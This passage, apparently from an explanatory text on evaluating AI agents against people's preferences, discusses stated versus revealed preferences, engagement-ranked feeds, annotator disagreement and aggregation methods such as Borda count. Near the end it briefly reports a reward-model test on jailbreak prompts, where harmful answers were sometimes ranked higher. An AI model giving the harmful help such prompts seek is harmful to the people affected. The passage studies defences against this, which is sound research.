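An agent given no information about the participant matched 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt added six. Two choices worked as well as the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistency. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so Claude was probably using most of the information in them.

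The gap between the choices and the prompt is statistically significant but small. Three percentage points on 13 questions is less than half a question per person. The two agents disagreed on 25 of every 100 predictions, and since every question had two options, exactly one of them was right each time. Given the three-point lead, the agent with the choices was right in about 14 of those 25 cases and the agent with the prompt in about 11. So even when the agents were scored against people's choices, the prompt was the better guide in roughly 44% of the disagreements. The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the rest were tied.

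Ellis and Huang think the prompts fell short because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Human prompts averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. Claude's prompts predicted people's later choices about as well as their earlier choices did, so a written prompt can evidently convey those preferences. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, wrote less predictive prompts. It matched only 71% of choices when it worked from its own prompts, but 74% when it worked from Claude's.

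The prompts did worst for people whose choices broke the usual theory of rational choice in ways first described by the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. Now divide both chances by four, which leaves a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Expected utility theory requires her to stay with the $30, because both options have shrunk by the same factor, but many people switch to the $40. (Savage's two answers about the $500,000 were a related pattern.)

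Each participant could show up to four patterns of this kind in the first 13 choices. Among the 25% who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each pattern lowered the prompt agent's score by 4.1 points and the choice agent's by 2.6. The estimates imply that the choice agent would lead by about seven points for someone with all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to describe how much she values each amount of money, but someone who doesn't must also describe how she treats the odds.

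Participants were poor judges of which agent suited them. They had to pick one of the two to act for them, and 56% (excluding ties) picked the one that matched them better, which isn't significantly different from chance. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. On average, those who picked the prompt agent believed it matched them better than the other agent did, when it actually matched them worse. An evaluator who lets each person choose her own reference would run into the same problem.

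### A test made of choices

Scoring against later choices gives the agent trained on choices some advantage, because many of the later questions closely resembled earlier ones. One easy pair and one hard pair were repeated with the stakes multiplied by ten, and the other five easy and hard pairs were slight variations. The six pairs that tested for Allais-type patterns kept their structure but had new odds and no longer offered a certain prize. About half of the second round was therefore close to a retest, within a session that took 27 minutes on average. On those questions, the choice agent could earn credit for predicting anything that people repeated, including a misunderstanding.

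A participant might write "always take the higher average payment" but then choose the safer lottery on four of the 13 later questions because, as in the first round, the chance of winning nothing puts her off at the last moment. An agent that learned this pattern from her first-round choices would match all 13 of her later choices, while one that followed her prompt would match nine (69%). These match rates would be the same whether she described her preferences badly or described them well and then failed to act on them.

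The success of Claude's prompts doesn't show which explanation is right, because Claude wrote them from participants' choices. They describe what participants did, while a participant's own prompt may describe what she meant to do. The link with Allais-type patterns is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who states a consistent rule and then breaks it to get a sure or nearly sure prize would also be harder to predict from her prompt than from her choices.

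The design has a reasonable defence. Participants wrote their prompts with their choices in view, which should have made the prompts match the choices more closely. Nobody told them that the later choices would serve as a benchmark, so they had no reason to imitate their earlier answers. And if an agent's job is to pick lotteries as its user would, the user's own picks are the natural benchmark. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that other settings would be harder. Where people are impatient or say what sounds respectable, their true preferences, and therefore the agent's score, may be unclear.

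A fairer test would score both agents against people's stated judgments as well as their choices. Participants could come back a week later, choose between new lotteries, and separately judge some written rules for choosing between lotteries ("I would rather have a sure $20 than any gamble worth less than $30 on average"). If the choice agent also predicted people's answers about the rules better, the case for choices would be much stronger. If each agent did better on the kind of data it was trained on, the 74% and the 71% would mostly reflect how closely the training data resembled the test.

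Neither agent could have matched close to 100% of choices. Five of the first 13 pairs came from Agranov and Ortoleva, whose participants often changed their answers when they saw the same hard question again. Both agents matched at least 95% of choices on the easy pairs but no more than 70% on the others. Without a proper retest, nobody can tell how much of that shortfall a better agent could have avoided.

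When an agent had both the prompt and the earlier choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Judged against later choices, following the prompt so often looks like a mistake, since the earlier choices matched the later ones in slightly more than half of Claude's conflicts. But a user who had written clear instructions might be annoyed if her agent overruled them because of something she did last month.

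### Paying in theory and paying in cash

Ellis and Huang's participants could lose money by writing a careless prompt, but most statements carry no such risk. Economists have spent decades measuring what difference that makes. To value something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river, they often ask people what they would pay for it. The amounts people state are usually higher than the amounts they pay when the money is real, and this gap is called *hypothetical bias*.

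Studies disagree about how far the amounts people say they would pay exceed what they actually pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both amounts in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual amounts was only 1.35, lower than the common belief that people overstate by a factor of two or three. A larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found a factor of two.

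Some of this disagreement could come from a few extreme results. Murphy and colleagues report that the ratios were heavily skewed by a long tail of large values. If five studies found ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.35, 2.0 and 8.0, the median would be 1.35 and the mean 2.71, so the small figure and the "two or three" could both describe the same data. Removing the last study would bring the mean down to about 1.39. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* criticises earlier authors for removing such outliers arbitrarily. The choice of statistical model also affects the answer.

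How researchers ask also matters. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they answered in other ways. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves object to dividing answers simply into hypothetical and real. If a respondent thinks a survey will influence whether a river gets cleaned, or who pays for it, her answer has consequences and she may distort it to get the outcome she wants. On their view, an evaluator should ask what people believed their answers would lead to.

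Correcting for the bias can change the verdict on an agent. The traveller's cheaper ticket saved $120 but added sixteen hours to the trip, so it was the better choice only if she values her time at less than $7.50 an hour. Suppose she tells an evaluator that she would pay $12 to avoid an hour of layover. Dividing that figure by 1.35 gives $8.89, which means the agent should buy the shorter trip, but dividing it by two gives $6, which means the agent should buy the cheaper one.

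Applying either number to one person in this way would be a mistake, because both are averages over many people and many kinds of goods, and some people understate. The traveller's earlier answer of $5 was already far below her true figure, and adjusting it to $2.50 would have made the evaluator's estimate worse.

Hypothetical bias can't explain the gap that Ellis and Huang found, because they paid people for good prompts as well as for good choices. The prompts fell short because people worded their preferences poorly or didn't know them well enough. In an ordinary survey, an evaluator may have to deal with both that problem and answers from people who have nothing at stake.

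### More use and less benefit

Choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want. This is easiest to see on social media, where companies rank posts mostly by predicting what users will do with them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that such a company can make its users worse off even if its only aim is to make them happy. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

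The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self carries on automatically if the item appealed to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self enjoys the feed until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. While it still wants more, an item is worth v to it on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

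A session therefore has two stages. In the first, the user sees items she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. In the second she has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the stages gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is below zero. Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that she wants ten items on average, and the platform makes its content steadily harder to stop viewing.

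| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items she wanted | Items after she had had enough | Total items | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

If a platform tries a new ranking and sessions grow from 10 items to 14, it will probably count this as a success, but session length doesn't show whether she benefits. The ranking may have raised p to 0.8, which cuts her benefit from 5 to 1, or it may have found better material and raised q to about 0.93, so that she wants all 14 items and her benefit rises to 7. If the platform keeps maximising session length along the path in the table, it will stop at 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to her. If it tries to lengthen sessions even slightly more, she will quit abruptly, right after her heaviest use.

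Tempting content can be good for her. Suppose that items with more pull are also better, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 and her sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. As p rises further, her benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90, while her sessions lengthen to nearly 19 items. Longer sessions therefore go with greater benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

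Kleinberg and colleagues state that they count only the considered self's benefit. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and session lengths could never confirm it. Someone who has had an awful day might say that an hour of silly videos was exactly what she wanted. The model also can't show how often real feeds behave like the table, and finding that out requires asking users.

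### What Twitter users wanted to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

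The second set of tweets is needed because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows furious accounts will see furious tweets under any ranking, so the algorithm's effect can be seen only in the difference between the sets. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. If time spent and stated wishes measured the same thing, users should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets.

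People preferred tweets from the ranked feed to unranked ones very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the unranked ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed had more tweets attacking the other political side (a difference of 0.24) and angrier tweets (0.47). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the ranked political tweets also left people with a lower opinion of their political opponents.

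Overall, clicks and stated wishes agreed, though only barely, and the clear conflict was about politics. A critic of engagement ranking might have predicted more disagreement. An evaluator who treated engagement as worthless would lose a reference that seems tolerable for recipes and football.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that each user most wanted. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common as in the ranked feed. Half of the available tweets had come from the engagement ranking, so they may have included few polite ones by opponents.

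Some people probably disowned angry tweets in the survey because it was easy and sounded better. But the answers seem at least partly sincere, because users who mainly wanted to look good would hardly have asked for fewer tweets from their opponents while keeping tweets that insulted those opponents.

The audit has other limits. It captured a single moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is slower and more deliberate than scrolling through a feed.

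### Likes, reposts and replies

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, suggests that "what people choose" is too broad a category. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They correlated each user's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, with the ranking of those values in the user's feed, based on a language model's labels of the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

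Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.302), but posts the algorithm moved up the feed matched them worse than chance (−0.150). The researchers then looked at what users did with posts over the following 24 hours.

| Fit with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
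| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Reposting shows a post to one's own followers, and people seem to repost mostly what they endorse, but they often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect a feedback loop in which Democrats reply angrily to posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

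The study didn't test that explanation directly, and the evidence on replies is thin. The analysis of personal engagement covered 961 events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65. A replication again found a worse fit for Democrats than for Republicans, but the fit with promoted posts was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. Even so, an evaluator who counts replies and reposts together would be mixing posts that people endorse with posts that provoke them.

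A feed can also change the preferences that an evaluator later measures. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed raised engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, so the effect may depend on the platform or on the direction of the switch. If the result holds up, neither a person's clicks nor her survey answers are an independent standard for scoring a system that has served her for months, because the system has influenced both.

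### Better ways of asking

Interviewing people may help them describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described the feed they wanted in an interview and others used a structured form. Each then compared the resulting feed with a baseline feed. Those interviewed preferred their own feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, with the rest neutral. For those who used the form, the figures were 33% and 28%. An interview probably brings out things that a form doesn't cover, much as Claude's longer prompts contained things that participants had left out. However, the paper tested each group against neutrality, and the result was clear only for the interview group. A direct comparison between the groups would be stronger evidence that interviews work better.

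Short lists of interests capture the broad outline of what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined 698 users of a personalised news service and found that the category each user clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases. The lists missed much of the smaller variation in what people read. An agent scored against such a list could do well by showing only football to someone who lists football but also reads about medicine once a week.

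Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to each design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves, to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers. The participants said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The feeds they designed drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying.

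The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out people who didn't have one. Only four of the 38 otherwise suitable people fell into that group, though everyone had been looking at a mock feed. Designing for someone else also has a drawback, because people may choose worthier reading for a stranger than they would want on their own phones.

### Choices made in advance

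Records of when people open or block an app have some of the strengths of both what people say and what they choose. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self controls much of the scrolling, but only the considered self decides whether to open the app. That decision requires giving something up, and the pull of the next item plays no direct part in it. It is an imprecise measure of the visit's value, since the user in the table opens the app whether the visit is worth 5 to her or only 1. A user who installs a blocker at noon that will lock her out at midnight gives an evaluator much more information.

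The traveller could do something similar by setting a filter on a booking site that hides every itinerary with a stop of more than five hours. She would be stating a rule, as in a prompt, but also giving up the cheap tickets that the filter hides. If she switches it off whenever the saving passes $150, the evaluator learns roughly what the rule is worth to her. The evaluator couldn't learn this from her old bookings if every ticket on offer at the time had a long stop.

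Advance choices can go wrong too. She may set the filter because she vaguely dreads airports, then find that she enjoys a long afternoon in Singapore. Bernheim and Rangel's dispute about two choices, one made a day ahead and one made at the moment, applies here too, and the filter doesn't resolve it. But an evaluator who has the filter, the instruction and the bookings can at least see where they conflict. The instruction to find "the cheapest flight" is a weak defence for booking a nineteen-hour stop that her filter would have hidden.

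## When annotators disagree with each other

The traveller's filter, instruction and bookings may conflict, but they all come from one person. Many AI systems serve thousands of people, who may want different things even if each person's preferences are clear and consistent.

Suppose 100 stakeholders choose between A and B on a long list of questions, and on every question 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. An agent that must give everyone the same answer, as a comment filter does, always picks A. It scores 100% against the majority's answers and 60% against the individuals' answers. No such agent can score above 60% against the individuals' answers, because each time it picks B it matches only 40 people. If the size of the majority varies from question to question, the highest possible score is the majority's average share.

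The 60% doesn't show who loses, because the vote counts are the same whether the same 40 people lose every vote or a different 40 lose each time. In the first case, the agent matches 60 people on everything and 40 people on nothing. In the second, it may match everyone about 60% of the time.

When annotators disagree, an agent can be measured against three kinds of reference. A *majority* reference keeps only the most common answer, an *individual* reference keeps each annotator's answers, and a *distributional* reference keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer. The set of shares for one question, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, is called a *soft label*.

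### Three people with no group ranking

A group choosing among three or more options may have no ranking for an agent to match. Suppose the traveller, her brother and a friend have one free day together in Washington.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Museum | River walk | Ballgame |
| Brother | River walk | Ballgame | Museum |
| Friend | Ballgame | Museum | River walk |

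Two of the three people prefer the museum to the river walk, two prefer the river walk to the ballgame, and two prefer the ballgame to the museum. Any ranking an agent proposes will contradict at least one of these majorities, so it can match at most two of the three. An agent that treated each pair separately could match all three, but it could then swap the ballgame for the river walk, the river walk for the museum, and the museum for the ballgame again, with two people approving each swap.

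The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century. The student who priced his bets inconsistently had a similar cycle in his own answers, but here each person is consistent. The three could draw lots, or let the brother decide because it's his birthday, and an agent could then be faithful to that procedure, but there would still be no group ranking behind it.

### Separating slips from opinions

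The 60/40 arithmetic assumed stable answers, but annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so a split vote may reflect slips as well as differences of opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to remove the slips and score an agent against each person's stable opinion. This opinion, called the *primary label*, is the answer the person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

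Their main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Between four and ten annotators judged whether each comment was toxic, and in about 100,000 cases an annotator judged the same comment again.

The method first estimates how often annotators slip. Few people judged the same comment more than once, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar votes. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This implies that each answer had a 17.6% chance of being a slip, by the same formula that links retest agreement to errors.

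The next step recovers the stable opinions. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Then

corrected share = (observed share − slip rate) / (1 − 2 × slip rate) = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65

Correcting for slips makes the majority larger because it has more people who can slip, so more of its answers are mistakenly counted for the minority than the other way around. If the slip rate were higher than the minority's share, the method would treat every minority answer as a slip and leave only the majority's answer.

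Finally, the evaluator draws at least ten labels at random from the corrected split and scores the agent's answer against each. An agent that calls this comment toxic gets about 65% of the credit, whereas it would get full credit if scored against the majority label.

The best-known result is a fall in ROC AUC on the toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best published system scored 0.95 against majority labels, while 0.73 is the score of an imaginary *oracle* that always gives the majority's answer. To compare scores for the same system, Gordon and colleagues tested a popular neural network, which fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

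These results are for 2021 systems, but a newer model wouldn't remove the problem, because the oracle already agrees with every majority label. A system could still score above the oracle's 0.73, since the oracle answers only yes or no and ROC AUC rewards ranking comments by how many people would object to them. The figure also depends on how the slips are estimated. Gordon and colleagues got 0.81 when they ignored the repeats and predicted each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators, as a film recommender might, and 0.70 when they didn't correct for slips.

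The penalty is much smaller where people agree. The oracle's adjusted accuracy was 99.7% on deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, 79.5% on rating adult content and 62.6% on judging whether articles were credible. A check on 577 of the toxicity comments supports the method only partly. At least one annotator had judged each of these comments three or more times, so that annotator's usual answer was known. The correction closed only 27.4% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy based on those usual answers.

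Later researchers moved from correcting scores towards predicting each annotator's judgments. In *jury learning*, which Gordon and others proposed in 2022, a model predicts how each annotator would vote, and a developer chooses which annotators sit on the "jury" that decides.

### Keeping disagreement or cleaning it up

*Perspectivists* want to keep annotators' different views in the reference instead of collapsing them into one label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, collects much of the evidence for this view. Annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgements of toxicity, including in African American English. Members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. If two academics outvote one community member on such a post, the final label may overrule the only annotator who understood it.

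But some variation comes from carelessness or unclear instructions. Xu and Jurgens also list fatigue, confusing interfaces and annotators who pick whatever labels earn the most money. An evaluator who preserves every answer will preserve this noise along with the annotators' perspectives. Demographic differences don't consistently explain disagreement in less socially charged tasks.

In Ohman and Koufakou's *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three annotators labelled the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them each found an emotion in well over a thousand sentences, and the third found one in only 184. Her labels weren't concentrated in the book's most intense moments, as they presumably would have been if she had read it as mostly unemotional. She had also left similar gaps in other research tasks. Ohman and Koufakou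 concluded that she hadn't engaged much with the task.

Counting only the sentences she labelled raised her average agreement score with each of the other two annotators from about 0.08 to between 0.38 and 0.40. The other two scored 0.49 with each other. Ohman and Koufakou therefore treated her blanks as missing answers. This choice affects the soft labels. When the other two mark a sentence as sad and she leaves it blank, the soft label for sadness is 1.0 if the blank is treated as missing and 0.67 if it counts as a no.

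Having annotators label some items twice can show how much disagreement to expect from carelessness. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), nine annotators judged whether 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments were sexist. Three native speakers labelled each of the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan sets. When they saw 96 of the comments again, they gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average. If the three annotators of a comment shared one opinion, slips at that rate would split their vote on about 10% of comments, but they split on 34.1%.

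So carelessness didn't cause most of the disagreement, but the instructions still could have. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist and another labelled 55%. They may hold different views about women or may have read the definition of sexism differently, and having each of them label the same comments twice wouldn't show which.

Asking for reasons helps here. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. They then judged whether every label and explanation, including their own, made sense. A label that even its author no longer defends is probably a mistake. If the author stands by it and the others can follow her reasoning, there is a good case for keeping it. (An annotator may also accept two answers as equally good, which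 isn't disagreement at all.)

### Scoring against the votes

Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition that scored systems in both of the perspectivist ways. In one task, a system predicts the soft label, and its score is the distance between the predicted and the actual distribution. For unordered categories they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences for each answer. If 60% of annotators say A and 40% say B, and a system predicts 90% and 10%, the distance is

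|0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6

With two possible answers, 0 is a perfect prediction and 2 is the worst possible.

Rating scales need a measure that penalises a prediction less the closer it is to the real answer. Four annotators in the competition's data rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The Manhattan distance penalises predicting 3 instead of 4 as heavily as predicting −5 instead of 4. For ratings, the competition therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which counts how many steps the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones.

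In the other task, a system predicts what each named annotator said. The score is the share of wrong predictions or, for rating scales, the average size of the error.

The references can favour different agents, as the original 60/40 questions show.

| What the agent does | Match with majority | Match with individuals | Distance from soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 60% | 0.8 |
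| Answers A at random 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Gives each person the answer they prefer | Does not apply | 100% | 0 |

The second agent reproduces the vote perfectly but serves people worse than the first. Gordon and colleagues object to soft labels for this reason, since a website must eventually either remove a comment or leave it up. Soft labels suit a system that forecasts how people will react or warns a moderator that they will be divided, but an agent that acts needs to be scored on its action. The third agent has the best results in the table, but they are only possible where people can get different answers, as when a travel agent books separate tickets for two passengers. A comment filter can't do this because it must either delete a comment or publish it.

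### Who gets predicted worst

Recent systems can predict individual annotators' labels well enough to be useful. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave language models ten examples of an annotator's past labels and asked them to predict the next label. Adding up the predictions for all of an item's annotators also produced competitive soft labels.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels. The models predicted the majority label about equally well in all three cases. On average, the distance between their predictions and the annotators' actual votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels. But training on soft labels can make a model less accurate on items where all the annotators agree.

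The average for soft labels combines two opposite effects. Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to split votes in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further from unanimous votes in six. This is probably because the models became less confident about everything. For example, a model might lower its forecast that an annotator will call a comment sexist from 90% to 80%. Its distance from the annotators then falls from 0.47 to 0.27 if two of the three said yes, but doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 if all three did.

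A model that could identify the comments that divide people could lower its confidence on only those. None of the models Bazaid and Zubiaga tested identified them reliably. The best model scored 0.67 at ranking comments with split votes above comments with unanimous votes, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple method based on word counts scored 0.60.

Stronger general-purpose models also have difficulty with contested comments. The recent OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra and the two Arabic models trained on majority labels disagreed with the majority on 30% to 45% of split votes and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. One of the three annotators picked at random would disagree with the majority on a third of split votes, so the models' 30% to 45% is not as bad as it looks.

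The majority score also didn't show that GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with some annotators more than others. On the Moroccan comments, it matched two annotators 83% to 85% of the time and the third, who called far fewer comments sexist, 73% of the time. The model often flagged religious advice about modest dress as sexist. It wrongly flagged 35 such comments that both Arabic models got right, and all three annotators had called 23 of them not sexist.

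People who often disagree with others are generally harder to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets. The squared error of the predictions rose by 2.5% of the scale's squared range for each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement with others exceeded the average. On a 100-point scale, one standard deviation would raise a typical error from 25 points to about 30.

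They had also expected worse predictions for people who supplied fewer answers, but found no significant effect. That is surprising if the methods learn each person's views from her own answers. It would make more sense if the methods rely mainly on other people's answers, which works badly for anyone with unusual opinions.

Careless annotators also disagree with others, and no method can predict random answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to have removed invalid answers, so their result may reflect inattention as well as unpopular opinions. Showing annotators some items twice would help to separate the two, because an annotator who disagrees with everyone else but answers consistently has views that a better method could learn.

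### A ranking that nobody holds

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons from many people, without telling the model who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

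When a developer fits the usual Bradley-Terry formula to data from annotators who disagree, the fitted scores provably rank the options by *Borda count*, given unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins on average against the others, so the developer may be using a voting rule without intending to.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question about medication with a detailed answer, a short cautious answer or a refusal. Sixty per cent of people rank the responses in that order. The other 40% think the details are dangerous, so they rank the short answer first, the refusal second and the detailed answer last.

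| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 40% against full, 100% against refusal | 70% |
| Full answer | 60% against short, 60% against refusal | 60% |
| Refusal | 40% against full, 0% against short | 20% |

The pooled ranking puts the short reply first, the full answer second and the refusal last. Nobody in the group ranks them that way, and 60% of people prefer the full answer to both alternatives. The short reply may be a decent compromise, but its lead depends on which options the developer included. Without the refusal, the full answer wins by 60 to 40.

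The fitted formula predicts that people will choose the full answer over the short one 42% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. A developer would notice this mismatch by checking the predictions against the raw comparisons, but not by looking only at the final scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by lying under this rule. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer a refusal to the short reply, the short reply's average drops to 40% and the refusal's rises to 50%, so the full answer wins. The pooled data would then show a preference for refusals that the majority doesn't have.

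As a remedy, they propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without being told which raters had judged which quality, the model could detect that the combined data was missing information. They then used the models to score answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary model trained on all the comparisons ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model, which ranked answers by the low end of their predicted range, did so 13.4% of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

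The hidden context in that test was which question raters were answering, so the result doesn't show that the method would protect a minority with different values. Ranking by the low end favours answers that nobody strongly objects to, which could withhold something a minority badly needs.

### Whose answers count

All of these references depend on who supplied the answers. Gordon and colleagues warn that annotators may not represent the people a system affects, and that this can distort scores measured against individual annotators' answers even more than scores measured against majority labels.

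An evaluator should start by saying who the stakeholders are. They may include people who don't use the system. A comment filter affects the people who write comments, the people who read them and the people the comments are about, who may never visit the site. For a traveller's flight, the stakeholders may be just her and her brother.

The evaluator also needs enough annotators for each item. If the stakeholders split 60/40 and three of them, picked at random, judge an item, the minority's answer wins the vote 35% of the time. With 11 annotators it still wins 25% of the time, and with 51 about 7%. Three annotators will also be unanimous on 28% of such items, so a unanimous vote doesn't always mean the stakeholders agree. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three annotators for each of three dialects, two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. Their data are good evidence of how those nine people disagree,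 but can't show what share of Egyptians would find a comment sexist.

Their pilot study also shows how hard it can be to decide who belongs in an annotator group. At first they accepted anyone living in the target country. Some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest, including those of one participant with a different nationality, so they began requiring nationality, country of birth and residence to match. That rule is reasonable for studying how people raised in a culture judge sexism, but it would exclude millions of foreign residents if it were used to choose annotators for a filter that moderates what everyone in Saudi Arabia sees.

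Random sampling can miss small groups. If 5% of stakeholders belong to the group that a hateful comment targets, a random panel of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time. The evaluator can recruit extra members of that group and either report their scores separately or give their answers less weight in the overall figure so that it still reflects the population. In jury learning, the developer has to state the mix of annotators openly, which at least lets other people object to it.

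Even with a perfectly representative sample, counting how many people prefer each answer ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

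Suppose 80% of customers lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Showing it benefits customers by 1.2 points on average, but they would vote against it 80 to 20. Sampling more low-income students would help if the customers don't reflect the students the chatbot is meant to serve. If they do, the evaluator has to ask people how much the information matters to them and then decide how far a strong need should outweigh a mild annoyance. Giving strong feelings more weight would help the students who need the grant, but also anyone who exaggerates.

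## Comparing AI stand-ins with the people they represent

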